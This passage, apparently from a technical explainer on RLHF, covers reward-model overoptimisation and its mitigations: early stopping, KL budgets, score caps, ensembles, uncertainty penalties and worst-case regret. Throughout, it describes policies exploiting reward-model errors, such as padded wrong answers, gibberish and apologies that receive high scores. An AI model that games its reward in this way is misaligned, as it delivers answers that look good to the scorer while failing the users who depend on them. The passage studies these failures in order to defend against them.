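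The policy's internal activations may also give warning of overoptimisation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The paper compares the policy's internal states for eight overoptimised answers with those for eight normal ones and finds clear differences. Sixteen chosen examples are too few to show how often such a warning would be wrong.

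Yang and colleagues also tested a partial remedy. They left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time. With half of the criteria left out, the average gold score over the last 200 steps rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peak in medicine barely changed, at 31.5%.

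### Early stopping and KL budgets

A developer who had stopped the ordinary medical run at step 240 would have had a policy with a gold score of 31.2%, slightly better than the late average with criteria left out. Early stopping keeps the checkpoint with the highest gold reward:

chosen step = the step t at which the measured gold reward of π_t is highest.

This needs a gold measure that is independent of the training reward and precise enough to show a peak. If scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is about 1 point for an average over 1,000 answers but 3 points for an average over 100, which is as large as the whole decline in the medical run. The best of 30 noisy measurements also tends to be too high, so developers should choose the checkpoint on one set of questions and report its quality on another. An average can also keep rising while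 one type of mistake spreads, as happened with the drawers.

A KL budget doesn't need gold scores during training. It sets a maximum, K, and looks for the policy with the highest average proxy reward that satisfies

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ K.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did little more than stop training early, so the main problem is choosing when to stop. The right stopping point varies with the training method. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (May 2026), Wang, Liu and Blanchet compared several methods on one task, without a KL penalty. The table gives each method's highest gold reward, as a gain over the initial policy.

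| Method | Peak gold gain | Proxy gain at that point | KL divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| The same average minus their disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

A budget of 27 nats, which suits PPO here, would have stopped GRPO well before its peak. Developers therefore need at least one run with gold scores before they can set a budget, and should recheck the budget when they change the algorithm.

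The budget limits how much a reward model can overrate the policy's answers. Let the error be the proxy reward minus the true reward. By the inequality behind the divergence limit of Aouad and colleagues, for any λ above zero,

average error under π ≤ (1/λ) × [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log of the average of e^(λ × error) under π_ref].

If the errors on the reference policy's answers are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, the best choice of λ gives a limit of s√(2K), or about 3.2s when K = 5. Under the same budget, the true reward can rise by at most 3.2 of its own standard deviations, so a KL budget works well only when the errors are small compared with real differences in quality.

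With heavy-tailed errors, the average of e^(λ × error) is infinite for every λ, so the inequality gives no finite bound at any budget. Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can fail completely in this case.

A rough test for heavy tails is to score 100,000 answers from the reference policy and count how many exceed each of a series of evenly spaced thresholds. If the counts fall by a constant factor, such as 1,000, 100 and 10, the tail is roughly exponential. If they fall by smaller and smaller factors, such as 1,000, 200 and 70, the tail is heavier. But the test measures scores, not errors, and it can't detect anything rarer than one answer in 100,000.

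Capping the scores is an easy precaution. In the earlier example of a rare bad answer with a score of 5, a cap of 2 would reduce the bad share at β = 0.5 from 75% to 0.7%. The cap also removes differences between good answers that score above it, so developers should set it near the top of the normal range for good answers.

### Ensembles and uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of reward models that developers train separately and use together. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), by Coste and colleagues, takes up this defence. A common pessimistic score is

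pessimistic score = average of the scores − λ × their standard deviation.

Separately trained reward models should agree on familiar answers and differ on strange ones. The table applies the formula to three reward models with λ = 1.

| Answer | Three scores | Average | Standard deviation | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Wrong and padded | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
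| Gibberish that one model overrates | 9.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 3.0 | 5.2 | −2.2 |

The penalty deals with the gibberish, but the padded answer still wins because all three models share a bias towards length. Reward models that learn from the same comparisons, or start from the same language model, are likely to share many such errors. If half of the variance in each model's error is common to all of them, averaging five models removes 40% of the variance and averaging fifty removes only 49%. Eisenstein and colleagues state the method's limits in the title of their 2024 paper, *Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

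Ensembles of reward models have had mixed results. In the experiments on regularising hidden states, averaging three models' scores or taking the lowest raised accuracy on unfamiliar data by about three percentage points. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, both ensembles reached a lower peak quality than PPO with a single reward model. Ensembles might help more by slowing the decline in quality after the peak, which the peak itself doesn't measure. Bukharin and colleagues found with their attacker that disagreement between models is a better signal for extreme answers than for ordinary ones.

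A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty from its training data. If the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation h, the uncertainty in the difference between two scores is proportional to

u = √(Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ),

where Δ is the difference between the two answers' representations. The matrix Σ adds up the products of such differences over all the training pairs, plus a small constant to keep it invertible. The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues subtracts a multiple of this kind of uncertainty.

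If a single feature differs by 1 within each of 10,000 training pairs and the constant is 1, u is 1/√10,001, or about 0.01. For a feature that never differs within a pair, such as whether the text is language at all, u is 1, about a hundred times as large. The formula therefore detects directions that no comparison constrains. It can't detect a near miss whose representation is almost the same as the right answer's, because Δ and u are then both close to zero. It also doesn't correct biased labels, because a label reduces u by the same amount whether it is right or wrong.

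Pessimism also does harm when the reward model scores an answer correctly. A new and correct proof may be as unlike the training data as gibberish is, and a strong penalty on uncertainty would stop the policy from learning to write it.

### Worst-case reward and worst-case regret

Wang and colleagues argue that pessimistic methods should minimise worst-case regret, rather than maximise worst-case reward as they usually do. Regret is the gap in reward between the chosen policy and the policy that would have been best if the developers had known the true scores. The worst case covers all true scores that differ from the proxy scores by a total of up to δ for each prompt.

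For answers with proxy scores r̂ᵢ and probabilities πᵢ, the two approaches maximise

- worst-case reward: average of r̂ − δ × (the largest πᵢ)
- worst-case regret: average of r̂ − the largest value of (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ)

Suppose there are three possible answers with proxy scores of 3, 2 and 0, and δ = 2.

| Policy | Probabilities | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the highest score | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
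| Best for worst-case reward | 50%, 50%, 0% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Best for worst-case regret | 75%, 25%, 0% | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The second policy splits its probability evenly between two answers to protect against a low reward, although one scores clearly higher. The third policy keeps most of its probability on the top answer. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the answers correctly, even with the wrong gaps between them, the regret method gives a true reward at least as high as the other method. In the example, if the proxy scores are exactly right, the average reward is 2.75 for the third policy and 2.50 for the second.

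A language model can't list every possible answer, so the training version estimates the correction from the answers in each group. It adds a bonus to the proxy reward, which discourages the policy from abandoning high-scoring answers it rarely writes. The assumed error δ grows with the KL divergence from the reference policy.

This method reached a peak gold gain of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 0.79 for worst-case reward. Each figure averages five runs, but the policy had only half a billion parameters, and the proxy and gold models were two sizes of the same small language model. The researchers also used a stronger reward model to set δ and tune the method, which a developer could only imitate by collecting independent judgements. The proof doesn't apply when a nearly correct answer scores above the right one, because the ranking is then wrong. Even at the method's peak, the proxy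 gain was 1.10 higher than the gold gain, so the method reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it.

### Caution before online training

Developers can also try to prevent reward hacking earlier, by keeping the policy close to its reference during offline training. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (June 2026) reported in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this may make later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO at three values of β, where a higher value keeps the policy closer to the reference. They then trained each version online against an ensemble of three small reward models and measured its true accuracy on school mathematics. They measured the damage by rescaling the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, then adding up the amounts by which the proxy exceeded the accuracy. The total was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and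 145.8 at the highest.

The proposed explanation is that cautious training narrows the range of answers the policy writes, leaving it few ways to raise its reward except by exploiting errors. The evidence for it is weak. Three numbers fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. The online penalty for moving also grew with β, so offline training was not the only thing that varied. The three policies had almost the same entropy before online training, and a derivation in the paper's appendix implies that a higher β should widen the range of answers.

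The measure of damage is also doubtful. For most of training, the rescaled proxy was lower than the rescaled accuracy. In one run the gap reached about minus three million, which suggests that a starting value was close to zero. The study is a reason to test cautiously trained policies as thoroughly as others, but not a reason to lower β.

### What the limits cost compared with a better reward model

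If a policy and a scalar reward model have 8 billion parameters each, scoring already adds about 25% to the policy's computing. The table shows how much each measure would add to that.

| Measure | Extra computing per token, relative to the policy's own |
|---|---|
| Cap on scores | Almost none |
| KL penalty or budget (one pass through the reference policy) | 25% |
| Uncertainty from a single reward model | Very little |
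| Worst-case regret (including the KL estimate) | About 25% |
| Five reward models instead of one | 100% |
| One reward model with 40 billion parameters instead of 8 billion | 100% |

An ensemble of five small reward models takes as much compute to run as one model five times the size. The larger model is often the better choice, because it can encode facts that all five small ones lack, whereas the ensemble mainly reduces the errors that its members don't share. Early stopping takes little compute but needs independent judgements. Thirty checks of 200 answers each, at 50 cents an answer, would cost $3,000, much less than the $20,000 for another 40,000 comparisons.

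Most limits preserve the best policy that a reward model can produce, and only the regret method clearly improved on that policy in these experiments. A better reward model can raise the peak substantially and needn't take more compute to run. Training with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model produced a much better policy than training with its 27-billion-parameter predecessor.

Better accuracy on fixed answers doesn't guarantee such a gain, as shown by the reversal Raychev and colleagues found with thinking judges. A developer with little money should therefore start with a cap, a KL budget and regular independent checks. If the gold reward peaks at a good enough level, stopping there is the cheapest solution. If the peak is too low, more limits are unlikely to help, and the money is better spent on improving the comparisons and the reward model.
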